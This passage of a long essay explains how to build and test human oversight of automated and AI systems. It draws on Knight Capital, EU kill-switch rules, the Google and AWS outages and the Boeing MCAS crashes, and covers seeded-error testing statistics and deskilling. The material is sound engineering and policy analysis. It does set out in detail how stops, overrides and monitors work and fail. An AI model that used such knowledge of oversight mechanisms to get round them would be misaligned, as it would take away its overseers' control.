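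Both were missing at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight's new router software reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing the function again. When the new software was installed, a technician forgot to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. On that server, the switch still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

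| Time on 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 am | An internal system sends staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 am | The market opens, the eighth server sends orders without end, and senior staff see a large position building up |
| Next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the fault while the router stays connected, and remove the new software from the seven healthy servers |
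| End of the 45 minutes | Knight stops the orders after 4 million trades in 154 stocks |

Removing the new software made matters worse, because the seven healthy servers then started Power Peg too. Reversing the most recent change is often a sensible first step, but here the older version contained the fault. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause. It would also have interrupted the router's normal trading, which was about 1 per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares, but the fault was losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

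The staff were technically skilled but understood little of what was happening. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't show the limits for each account and fell behind when trading was heavy. They also had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A company that runs the network controller could write such guidance in one sentence: if any link exceeds its measured capacity for a minute and nobody knows why, pause the controller first and diagnose afterwards. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under its market access rule.

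### Why a safe state is not always "off"

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and each has a rough equivalent for the network controller.

| Stop category | In a machine | In the network controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0: remove power immediately | A saw's motor loses power and the blade coasts to a halt | Kill the program, wherever it is in its cycle |
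| 1: stop under control, then remove power | The motor brakes the blade and then loses power | Complete or undo the current change, then shut down |
| 2: stop under control and keep the power on | A robot arm halts and its motors hold the load in place | Make no more changes, but keep measuring and raising alarms |

Cutting the power to a robot arm could make it drop its load, unless it has brakes that engage without power. Killing a network controller partway through a change can do similar damage. Suppose a reroute needs new forwarding rules on 12 routers and the program stops after seven. The other five still follow the old rules, and some traffic may circle between routers until they discard it. A controlled (category 1) stop avoids this, but it takes longer and relies on the faulty program to shut down correctly. Engineers can build both, using the controlled stop by default and an immediate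 stop if the controlled one doesn't finish within, say, 15 seconds.

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, because a machine that still has power can move again. In software, a category 2 stop lets the overseer keep the measurements, but something outside the controller has to prevent it from resuming.

A safe state also has to remain safe for as long as people need it. Routes that the engineer freezes at 3 am may suit the light night traffic but overload the north link by 9 am. Fixed routes with spare capacity stay safe for longer. Routing protocols such as OSPF can keep running underneath to route traffic around broken links.

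In financial trading, a sudden halt can cause harm. Suppose a program buys €10 million of shares and is about to sell index futures to protect against a fall in the market. If someone stops it between the two steps, the firm holds the shares without protection and loses €300,000 if they fall by 3 per cent. A large firm that abruptly withdraws its offers to buy and sell can also harm other traders.

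Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel some orders without cancelling them all. Article 14 also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

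*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets authority, ESMA, explains how to combine these duties. A firm doesn't need one button or one piece of software for all its systems. It can use a mixture of switches and procedures, including gradual ones that limit disorder, but a single decision by the firm must be enough to immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Cancelling orders alone would not have saved Knight, because the firm's router would have kept sending new ones and its completed trades would have remained. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the positions left over. Knight's were worth about $6.65 billion, roughly half in shares it had bought and half in shares it had sold without owning.

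### A stop that works when the system doesn't

If the stop command passes through the component that has failed, it may never arrive. The overseer of the network controller needs a route to the routers that avoids both the controller's software and the links it manages. One solution is a separate management network through which the engineer can withdraw the controller's permission to change settings. This works even if the controller has crashed or keeps sending commands, because the routers then reject them. Each router should confirm the withdrawal, because a router that missed it could cause the same trouble as Knight's eighth server.

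The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to have its own kill function and to use it at a member's request if the member is technically unable to delete its orders. Dependence on a supplier can also prevent a stop. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that firms should be able to suspend outsourced algorithms without the supplier's consent or help. A hospital could achieve this by sending every scan directly to its image archive and giving the CT tool only a copy. Scans would then still reach the radiologist if staff disconnected the tool.

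Even a stop that works can be slow. On 12 June 2025 a fault in Google's cloud services disrupted many websites and apps. Google's incident report, reproduced in full by a customer in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's services is allowed and within quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check along with a "red button" to switch it off. At about 10:45 am Pacific time, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The policy spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed every time the new check read the blank fields.

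Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. Most of the delay therefore came after the diagnosis, in getting the stop to the places that needed it. Engineers should include that delivery time in their time budget and measure it by testing the stop in advance.

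The outage also took down Google's page for reporting outages, so Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Alarms need the same independence as the stop control, because an overseer who can't see a fault won't know to use it.

### Limits and stages that give people time

Knight had set a $2 million ceiling on the account in which the unwanted positions first appeared, but hadn't connected it to any automatic control over orders. If the $6.65 billion built up at a steady rate, it grew by about $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at the ceiling would therefore have acted within the first second or so, before anyone could have read a screen.

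The EU trading rules require such blocks. Firms must set maximum values and volumes for orders and cap the number of messages they send. A throttle must count how often an algorithm repeats a strategy and disable the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated staff member switches it back on. The European Commission also requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event. At Knight's average pace, the firm would have added $12 million in positions before such an alert and nearly $150 million in each minute that staff spent considering it. The alert is still useful, but the automatic limit has to act first.

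In an AI-driven system, these limits belong outside the model, like the controller's overload check. Engineers also have to decide what happens if a limit check fails. Google plans to let Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when one of its checks breaks. This makes sense for a quota, because letting a few customers exceed theirs does less harm than a worldwide outage. But if the network controller's overload check fails, the controller should block the reroute, because an unchecked reroute could cut off emergency calls, whereas existing routes usually remain usable for a while.

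Making changes in stages limits the damage further, but only if the stages include everything that can trigger a fault. Google had released the new quota check region by region without trouble, because no policy yet used the faulty code. The policy that later triggered it went to every region at once. Google has since said that it will spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems. Similarly, the network company should try a new traffic policy in one branch office first, even if the controller's software hasn't changed.

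Staged changes are also easier to reverse. The controller should save the current forwarding rules before each reroute and check that they still work before restoring them. The old route may have failed in the meantime, or the old software version may contain a worse fault than the new one, as happened at Knight.

### Keeping the loop from undoing the override

An autonomic function repeats its cycle, so it can undo an override almost immediately. Suppose the engineer moves the backups from the south link to the north link because south is dropping calls. Ten seconds later, the controller detects that north is above 80 per cent and, because it still registers south as having room, moves the backups back. It would do the same each time the engineer repeated the override.

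A delayed command can cause the same problem. In October 2025, one brought down Amazon's cloud services in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the automated software that maintains the DNS records, which programs use to look up the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One component makes plans for the records, and three copies of another component, called Enactors, carry them out. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The first then overwrote this with its old plan, because its check was out of date. The second, which was deleting obsolete plans, deleted the old plan while it was in use. That left DynamoDB without any addresses and the automation unable to apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

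The network company can stop late commands from undoing an override by numbering every version of the settings. If the current version is 41, the engineer's override creates version 42. The routers then reject any plan that the controller based on version 41, whenever it arrives. They must compare the numbers at the moment of the change, because the Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor made its change.

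Version numbers don't stop the controller from making a new plan based on version 42, so the engineer also needs a hold, which forbids every autonomic function from changing a particular setting until a person releases the hold. A hold on the backups' route would also have to bind the energy saver, which could otherwise switch off the link the backups are using. Finding every function that might interfere is easier in ETSI's architecture, which assigns each adjustable setting to a single decision element.

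Holds create risk if people forget them. A hold placed after a fault in March could block a necessary reroute in June. But if it expires automatically, the original fault may return when nobody is watching. A reasonable compromise is to show each hold with its reason and owner, alert the engineer on duty before it is due to expire, and keep it in force until someone decides whether to lift it. If the controller learns from its traffic data, engineers should also mark the override period in that data so that later training doesn't treat it as normal operation.

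### Working by hand and starting again

Stopping the faulty function is often only the start of a recovery. AWS repaired the DNS records in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

| Pacific time, 19–20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the fault to DNS |
| 1:15 am | Temporary repairs bring back internal tools that they need for the recovery |
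| 2:25 am | All DNS records are correct again |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and restart selected machines to clear a jam in the system that launches virtual servers |
| 9:36 am | They switch off an automatic failover that is taking usable capacity out of service |
| 2:09 pm | They switch the failover on again |
| 2:20 pm | The disruption ends |

The jam happened because the launch system had lost contact with a very large number of machines and tried to register them all again. Registration took so long that attempts expired before they finished, then went back into the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so its engineers tried several measures before they found one that worked. Google had a similar problem in its larger regions, where all the restarting programs read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Recovery there took up to two hours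 and 40 minutes. When the network controller returns to service, it should therefore take back a few links at a time, with random delays between them.

The engineers chose their pause well at 9:36 am, when they switched off only the failover and left the load balancers running. The failover normally moves traffic away from faulty equipment. That morning, new servers were failing their health checks only because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, so the failover was removing capacity that customers needed. Afterwards, AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault, and planned a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer may remove.

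The people on duty must be able to manage manual operation. An engineer can't keep up with the controller's ten-second cycle, so its manual mode needs fixed routes, enough spare capacity and only a few decisions an hour. Engineers also need tools that don't depend on the failed system, and practice in manual control, as Bainbridge recommended. A hospital that switches off its CT tool must have enough radiologists to read urgent scans promptly. If it has cut their number because the tool made them faster, switching the tool off may no longer be safe.

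### Should overriding be easy?

Making intervention easy also makes it easy to override automation that is working properly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to replace cooling water that was escaping through a stuck valve. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the flow because they believed the reactor had too much water, and part of the core melted.

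How easy an intervention should be depends on what a mistaken one costs. Let p be the probability that the system is really at fault, H the harm that a justified stop prevents and C the cost of a needless one. Stopping is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, so p > C / (C + H)

Suppose pausing the network controller needlessly does 1 unit of harm, because a backup runs slowly, while a justified pause prevents 20. The engineer should then pause it as soon as the probability of a fault exceeds about 5 per cent. If a needless stop does 20 units of harm and a justified one prevents only 1, as might be true of emergency cooling, the threshold is about 95 per cent. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely during an incident, but designers can use them beforehand to decide which controls need one press and which need a second person or an independent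 reading.

A good safe state lowers C, which makes it much less risky to have a stop that is easy to trigger. If fixed routes and spare capacity are ready, an engineer who pauses the controller needlessly ten times a year does little damage. Otherwise, the company has a reason to discourage pausing, and its engineers may hesitate when there is a real fault.

Authority can follow the same logic. Any engineer on duty should be able to pause the controller, but restarting it or raising one of its limits should need more care. The trading rules have a similar asymmetry. Compliance staff must always have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. A firm may submit an order that its own controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise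 it.

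## How can human oversight be tested before deployment?

Before deployment, a company can use a checklist to confirm that its overseers have what they need, such as a stop button, a manual and a training record. It can also run an experiment in which it gives them faults to find and counts how many they catch. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum treat checklists and experiments as the two ends of a range.

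### Checklists and experiments

An auditor can turn the law into a checklist. Examples of items from Langer, Lazar and Baum include whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseers that people tend to trust AI outputs too much. This is quick and cheap, but oversight can pass every item and still not work. An auditor of Poland's employment service, for example, would have ticked the item on override powers, although those powers meant little in practice. Adding items doesn't solve the problem, because the list of skills, shift lengths and working conditions that might matter has no natural end.

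Researchers can test oversight in an experiment by asking overseers to monitor the system for a set time and recording whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and replace bad decisions with good ones. Researchers can also compare two displays or two training courses. These studies need experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply in other conditions. For example, radiologists who catch most errors on a weekday morning may catch fewer at night, or in a hospital with a different mix of patients. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the study when the software or staff change.

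Langer, Lazar and Baum worry about the burden on small companies, but also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if its results aren't clear enough.

This saves money, but it misses cases where the checklist gives a clear but wrong answer. For example, the answer to "Is there a stop button?" is yes even if the stop takes 40 minutes to reach the last server. It may be better to divide the work by type of question. Documents can show who has authority and how long the shifts are, and engineers can trigger the stop to see whether it works. Only a test with people can show whether they notice errors. The size of that test can depend on the risk, so a controller that moves only backups needs less testing than one that carries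 emergency calls.

### The stop first, then the screen

The order of the tests matters because an early fault can make later results hard to interpret. For example, if the override sometimes fails, testers may not know whether an engineer missed a problem or pressed a button that did nothing. The following order avoids this.

| Stage | Test for the network controller | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
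| 1. Stop and override | Trigger them under heavy load and during partial failures | Time until every router obeys |
| 2. Interface | Ask engineers to find information and use each control | Mistakes and their causes |
| 3. Individual overseers | Mix seeded errors with correct reroutes | Detection rate and false alarm rate |
| 4. Whole team | Run a realistic incident that continues through a shift change | Time until the network is safe |

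The first stage needs no overseers, so engineers can repeat it hundreds of times in a test network. They should trigger the stop when it is least likely to work: when traffic is at its peak, when only seven of 12 routers have received a new set of rules, when one router is unreachable, and after the controller's software has crashed. They should time the stop until the last router confirms that it no longer accepts the controller's commands, because the display may show "stopped" too early. If a router is unreachable, the stop can't be complete, and engineers should check that the display makes this clear.

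Slow runs matter more than the average. The time budget for the south link allowed three minutes for execution. If engineers trigger 59 stops under independently chosen conditions and all finish within three minutes, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of stops under such conditions would finish in that time. After each stop, they should replay the next morning's traffic to see whether the fixed routes can carry it. They should also send a delayed command from the controller to check that the routers reject it. For the CT tool, a hospital could switch the software off with 40 scans in the queue and check that all 40 still reach a radiologist.

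In the second stage, engineers who will oversee the controller use its final screens to carry out specific tasks, such as finding the age of a capacity record or placing a hold on a route. The testers look for mistakes that a better design could prevent. Finding these mistakes costs less if testing starts before the design is final. Idaho National Laboratory describes how designers of nuclear control rooms can test this way throughout the design process.

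### Planting errors

The third stage requires errors for which the testers know the correct answer. AESIA's "forced error" mode, which deliberately generates wrong outputs, can produce these. It must work only in test environments, because a false output in live use could cause a real mistake. The deployer uses it before release and for training. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose, so the test checks whether doctors can correct errors as well as detect them. AESIA does not specify how many errors to include or what score is needed to pass. A hospital that uses the mode for both training and testing also needs separate sets of errors, since doctors may remember the ones they have seen.

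Research on AI systems that review scientific papers offers a more detailed method, although it tests machines rather than people. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers made four versions of each paper. One was clean, to measure false alarms, and the other three contained four errors each, at three levels of severity from subtle to blatant. The researchers spread the errors over three copies because they thought a few errors per copy was more typical of real papers.

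Testers also have to check that a planted error is really an error. For *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers chose the sounder of two experiment designs, one original and one altered, before they learned what the flaw was. They then judged whether the flaw was valid, ambiguous or invalid. A hospital could do the same with two senior radiologists who take no further part in the test.

Measuring automation bias with seeded errors requires a comparison group that reads the same scans without the CT tool. If radiologists using the tool miss 30 per cent of the bleeds it left unmarked, the bleeds may simply be hard to see. But if the comparison group misses 10 per cent, the other 20 percentage points are evidence that the missing marks misled the radiologists who used the tool. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, and this comparison is one way to do it.

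### Better judgment or more suspicion?

An overseer can catch more errors either by distinguishing right from wrong outputs more accurately or by rejecting more outputs, both right and wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate the two. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence.

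Suppose an overseer has a detection rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. The sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A sensitivity of 0 means the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold for rejecting an output, called the criterion, is minus the average of the same two z values, here about 0.4. The overseer tends to accept outputs when the criterion is positive and to reject them when it is negative.

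A second overseer catches 95 per cent of the errors but wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the correct outputs. This person may look better at finding errors but has the same sensitivity as the first.

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Criterion | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right decisions if half the outputs are wrong | 87.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
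| Right decisions if 1 per cent are wrong | 95 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Share of interventions that are justified if 1 per cent are wrong | 14 per cent | 5 per cent |

The last row follows from the formula for alarms. Among 1,000 outputs, ten are wrong, and the first overseer catches eight of them but also rejects about 50 of the 990 correct outputs. Only eight of about 58 interventions are therefore justified. This may be acceptable if a needless intervention only delays a backup, but probably not if it delays an urgent operation.

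Accuracy is a poor measure of oversight when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, an overseer who accepts everything is right 99 per cent of the time but catches no errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with AI overseers, points out that accuracy can change because overseers become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or because they become more suspicious, and that these call for opposite changes in design. An overseer who struggles to tell them apart (low sensitivity) may need better evidence or training, while one who intervenes too readily or too rarely (an unsuitable criterion) may need clearer guidance on when to intervene. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about people who use AI advice, showing that two designs can lead to equal accuracy even when users apply different thresholds.

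The formula assumes that the evidence for wrong and correct outputs follows two normal curves of equal width. Testers should check this assumption if they have enough data. The formula also gives no finite answer when an overseer catches every error or raises no false alarms, which happens often in small tests.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a hospital wants to show that overseers catch at least 90 per cent of errors. If they catch all 29 independent errors in a test, the result supports that claim with 95 per cent confidence, because overseers who catch only 90 per cent of errors would catch all 29 with a probability of 0.9^29, or just under 0.05.

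If the hospital allows one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 46. More errors also make the test fairer to good overseers, as the last column shows.

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance of passing if the true detection rate is 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23 per cent |
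| 1 | 46 | 32 per cent |
| 2 | 61 | 41 per cent |

The hospital must choose a row before the test. If it planned for 29 errors but extended the test to 46 after seeing one miss, overseers with a true rate of 90 per cent would have about a 7 per cent chance of passing instead of less than 5.

Realistic tests take a lot of reviewers' time. If one output in 100 is wrong, a test with 29 errors needs 2,900 scans. At four minutes a scan, a radiologist would need more than 190 hours. Raising the share of errors to one in ten reduces this to about 19 hours, but reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common (the prevalence effect), so the test would overstate how well they would do in deployment.

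Sharing the work among several people helps, but their judgments aren't all independent. A radiologist who misunderstands the tool's score may make the same mistake on every scan. In the imagined study for Article 14, 20 radiologists each judged ten seeded errors, which makes 200 judgments. Statisticians correct for such groups with the formula:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the total number of judgments, m is the number per person, and r measures how much more alike one person's results are than those of different people. With r at 0.2, the 200 judgments carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. If r were 1, so that each radiologist either caught everything or missed everything, the 200 judgments would count as only 20.

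Suppose instead that three radiologists each catch ten errors out of ten. The hospital has 30 successes, more than the target of 29, but it has tested only three people. If some radiologists always miss such errors, they could make up as much as 63 per cent of the staff without contradicting the result at the 95 per cent level. Showing the same error to many people has a similar limit, because it tests more people but not more types of error.

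### From detection rate to remaining errors

The simplest estimate of what gets past the overseer is:

remaining error rate = machine error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If a machine gets 1 per cent of its outputs wrong and the overseer detects 80 per cent of those errors, 0.2 per cent of outputs remain wrong, assuming every detected error is corrected. If only 90 per cent of interventions succeed, the overseer removes 72 per cent of the errors and 0.28 per cent of outputs remain wrong.

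The estimate also leaves out the harm from false alarms. If one in ten of the first overseer's about 50 needless rejections leads to a wrong decision, that adds five errors to the two that remain, for a total of about seven, compared with ten if nobody had checked. If one in six led to a wrong decision, the check would not reduce the number of errors.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the detection rate from the test applies to the errors the machine makes in service. Suppose overseers catch 95 per cent of obvious errors and 20 per cent of faint ones. A test with 80 obvious errors and 20 faint ones gives a detection rate of 80 per cent. If the proportions are reversed in service, the rate falls to 35 per cent, and 6.5 outputs in 1,000 remain wrong instead of 2.

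The calculation also fails when the overseer and the machine rely on the same faulty information, or when several faults occur at once. The company should therefore estimate the remaining errors separately for each important type of fault and working condition. It can't do this for faults the test didn't include, because it has no detection rate to multiply by.

### The alerts that Boeing didn't simulate

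Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the tail stabiliser if a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, the left sensor read far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

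Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. Pilots had assessed this hazard in a simulator, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots could see a wheel turning beside them and the nose dropping, and they could feel the control column getting heavier.

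Boeing assumed that crews would easily recognise the problem, counter it immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes disconnecting the electric motor with two cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and led Boeing to classify the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

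The simulator tests left out the cause of the fault. In flight, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several procedures to follow while the aircraft was pushing its nose down.

| Flight | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Used the cutout switches, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, disconnected it again and landed safely |
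| Lion Air, the accident flight | Countered more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes, the last few only partly |
| Ethiopian Airlines | Apparently used the cutout switches but still had to pull hard on the column; the motor was apparently on again about half a minute before impact |

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider all possible alerts wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking such assumptions, a need that a joint study by the FAA and industry had identified in 2002. The NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

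An auditor could have ticked several checklist items, because pilots had a way to disconnect the motor and a procedure for doing so. Even a realistic test might have been misleading with only one crew. The pilots on the earlier Lion Air flight faced the same fault and landed safely, so the design might have passed if they had been the only participants.

Testers should therefore introduce a fault at its source and let it produce its usual symptoms. For the network controller, they would enter a false capacity for the south link instead of showing the engineer a single message that the link is overloaded. The engineer would then face dropped calls, warnings from several programs and perhaps a normal-looking graph from the controller.

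In a full team test, testers could trigger this fault ten minutes before the night shift takes over. The day engineer has placed a hold on one route, a customer is on the phone, and an unrelated alarm comes from a backup server. The night shift has the minimum staff the company allows. Testers measure how long the team takes to notice the fault, find its cause and make the network safe, and compare the total with the 20-minute time budget. They also check whether the night engineer knows about the hold. A team of good individual overseers can fail this test if each engineer assumes the other has dealt with the alarm.

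### Representative users in medicine and nuclear power

Regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants have long asked companies to test equipment with the people who will use it. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance covers one or more people using a medical device. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on control rooms covers a whole crew with its displays, procedures and alarms. The nuclear industry calls testing all of these together integrated system validation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) distinguishes this from ordinary validation because the product has to work with other systems.

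| | Medical devices | Nuclear control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 15 people from each distinct group of users, normally none of them employees of the manufacturer | Crews of real operators at minimum, normal and maximum staffing; no designers and nobody chosen for being especially good |
| Conditions | The final design, with realistic distractions, lighting and alarms | A simulator with the complete interface and the same noise and delays as the plant |
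| Training | The training that users will really get, then a gap of an hour to several days | The training that operators will really get, until performance is stable, but no practice on the test scenarios |
| Result | Mistakes that could cause serious harm, and the reasons for them | Pass or fail against set criteria, with further measures of workload and awareness |

The FDA's approach to training suits overseers such as a doctor who joins a hospital for a week and has had a short introduction to the CT tool, because it tests what users have forgotten. The NRC's approach tests what an experienced crew can do, so it better suits engineers who watch the same network every day.

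The FDA's minimum of 15 people rests partly on a 2003 experiment with 60 software users. Samples of 15 found at least 90 per cent of the program's known problems, and 97 per cent on average. The FDA (2016) warns that real devices and users differ too much for anyone to calculate a correct number in advance. It also says the test is meant to find and repair problems, not to measure how often they occur. A test with 15 participants would measure frequency poorly. If all 15 succeed, up to 18 per cent of users might still fail, and a problem that affects one user in 20 has a 46 per cent chance of not appearing.

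One FDA rule would be particularly useful for human oversight. If users make serious mistakes in the test, the manufacturer has to show with new data that its fix works, not simply promise more training or a clearer manual. Under the same rule, a provider whose overseers failed to catch wrong outputs could not just add a warning about automation bias without showing that it worked.

The NRC pays more attention to how the test itself can influence people. Participants may try to produce the result that they or the testers want, and testers may unintentionally give hints. In its guidance, the NRC therefore asks for standard instructions, a varied order of scenarios and a trial run with people who don't take part in the real test. A second person or group has to check the analysis. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes a 2019 validation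 in which outside companies planned and ran the test to keep it independent.

Neither approach measures what share of a machine's rare errors people catch, so a company still needs seeded errors to find out. The FDA's method suits the second stage of testing, and the NRC's suits the fourth.

### How a good result can mislead

Too many seeded errors can distort a test even if every participant is attentive and rational. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a formula for the best rejection threshold, which depends on how common errors are, how sensitive the overseer is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless rejection, and the overseer's sensitivity is 2.5.

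| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best detection rate | Best false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent, as in service | 73 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 50 per cent, as in an unrealistic test | 99 per cent | 48 per cent |

The same person, making the best possible decisions, would catch 99 per cent of errors in the test and 73 per cent at work. Testers who can't use a realistic error rate should at least report sensitivity as well as the detection rate, because a change of threshold doesn't affect sensitivity. Sensitivity can still fall at work if people pay less attention.

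People are also more alert when they know that someone is watching. The NRC lists the wish to excel among the causes of bias, and notes that a test may lack the conflicts between productivity and safety that occur in real operation. For example, a radiologist in a test doesn't have 80 reports to finish. The hospital can reduce this difference by placing the seeded errors in a full-length simulated shift with the usual targets. It should tell participants that there may be errors, but not when. The most informative error is the first one after several quiet hours. Each participant can encounter only one of these per shift, so the test needs many people or many shifts.

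Planted errors are often too easy, because testers choose ones that are easy to think of and create. Omissions are a particular risk. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each a piece of missing information. People may have different weaknesses, but a test of the CT tool should include unmarked bleeds as well as false marks. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A hospital can make its test more realistic by first running the tool in shadow operation and then reusing the mistakes it makes on the hospital's own patients.

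Testing oversight is hardest when experts disagree about the right answer. A later scan can confirm a bleed, but no later measurement can settle whether a ranking of job applicants was fair, because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues accept that testers have to choose one definition before they can count unfair outputs as errors. The detection rate then measures only how well overseers apply that definition, not whether it was the right one.

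Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), ask whether an overseer at a company would be bound by the provider's idea of fairness. They conclude that expert testimony appears to be the only viable way, for now, to prove that automation bias has occurred or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it. That seems too pessimistic for the CT tool, where a comparison group and confirmed diagnoses can reveal the bias in a group of radiologists. Their conclusion is more convincing for hiring, though testers can still plant clear violations, such as two applications that differ only in gender but receive different scores. For disputed cases, testers can have several experts judge independently and report how often they agree, instead of treating the majority's view as the truth.

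## How can oversight be kept working after deployment?

A test of human oversight measures how well it works for one version of the system, used by certain people under a certain workload. All of these change after deployment. The vendor retrains the CT tool, and radiologists who had learned to spot its old mistakes now face different ones. The hospital buys another scanner, two experienced overseers leave, and the daily target rises from 60 reports to 80. Overseers may also get worse at the task itself, because the machine does much of it and they get less practice. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in 1983, and doctors have recently started to measure it.

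### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

The most widely discussed study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), which examined records from four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

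The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

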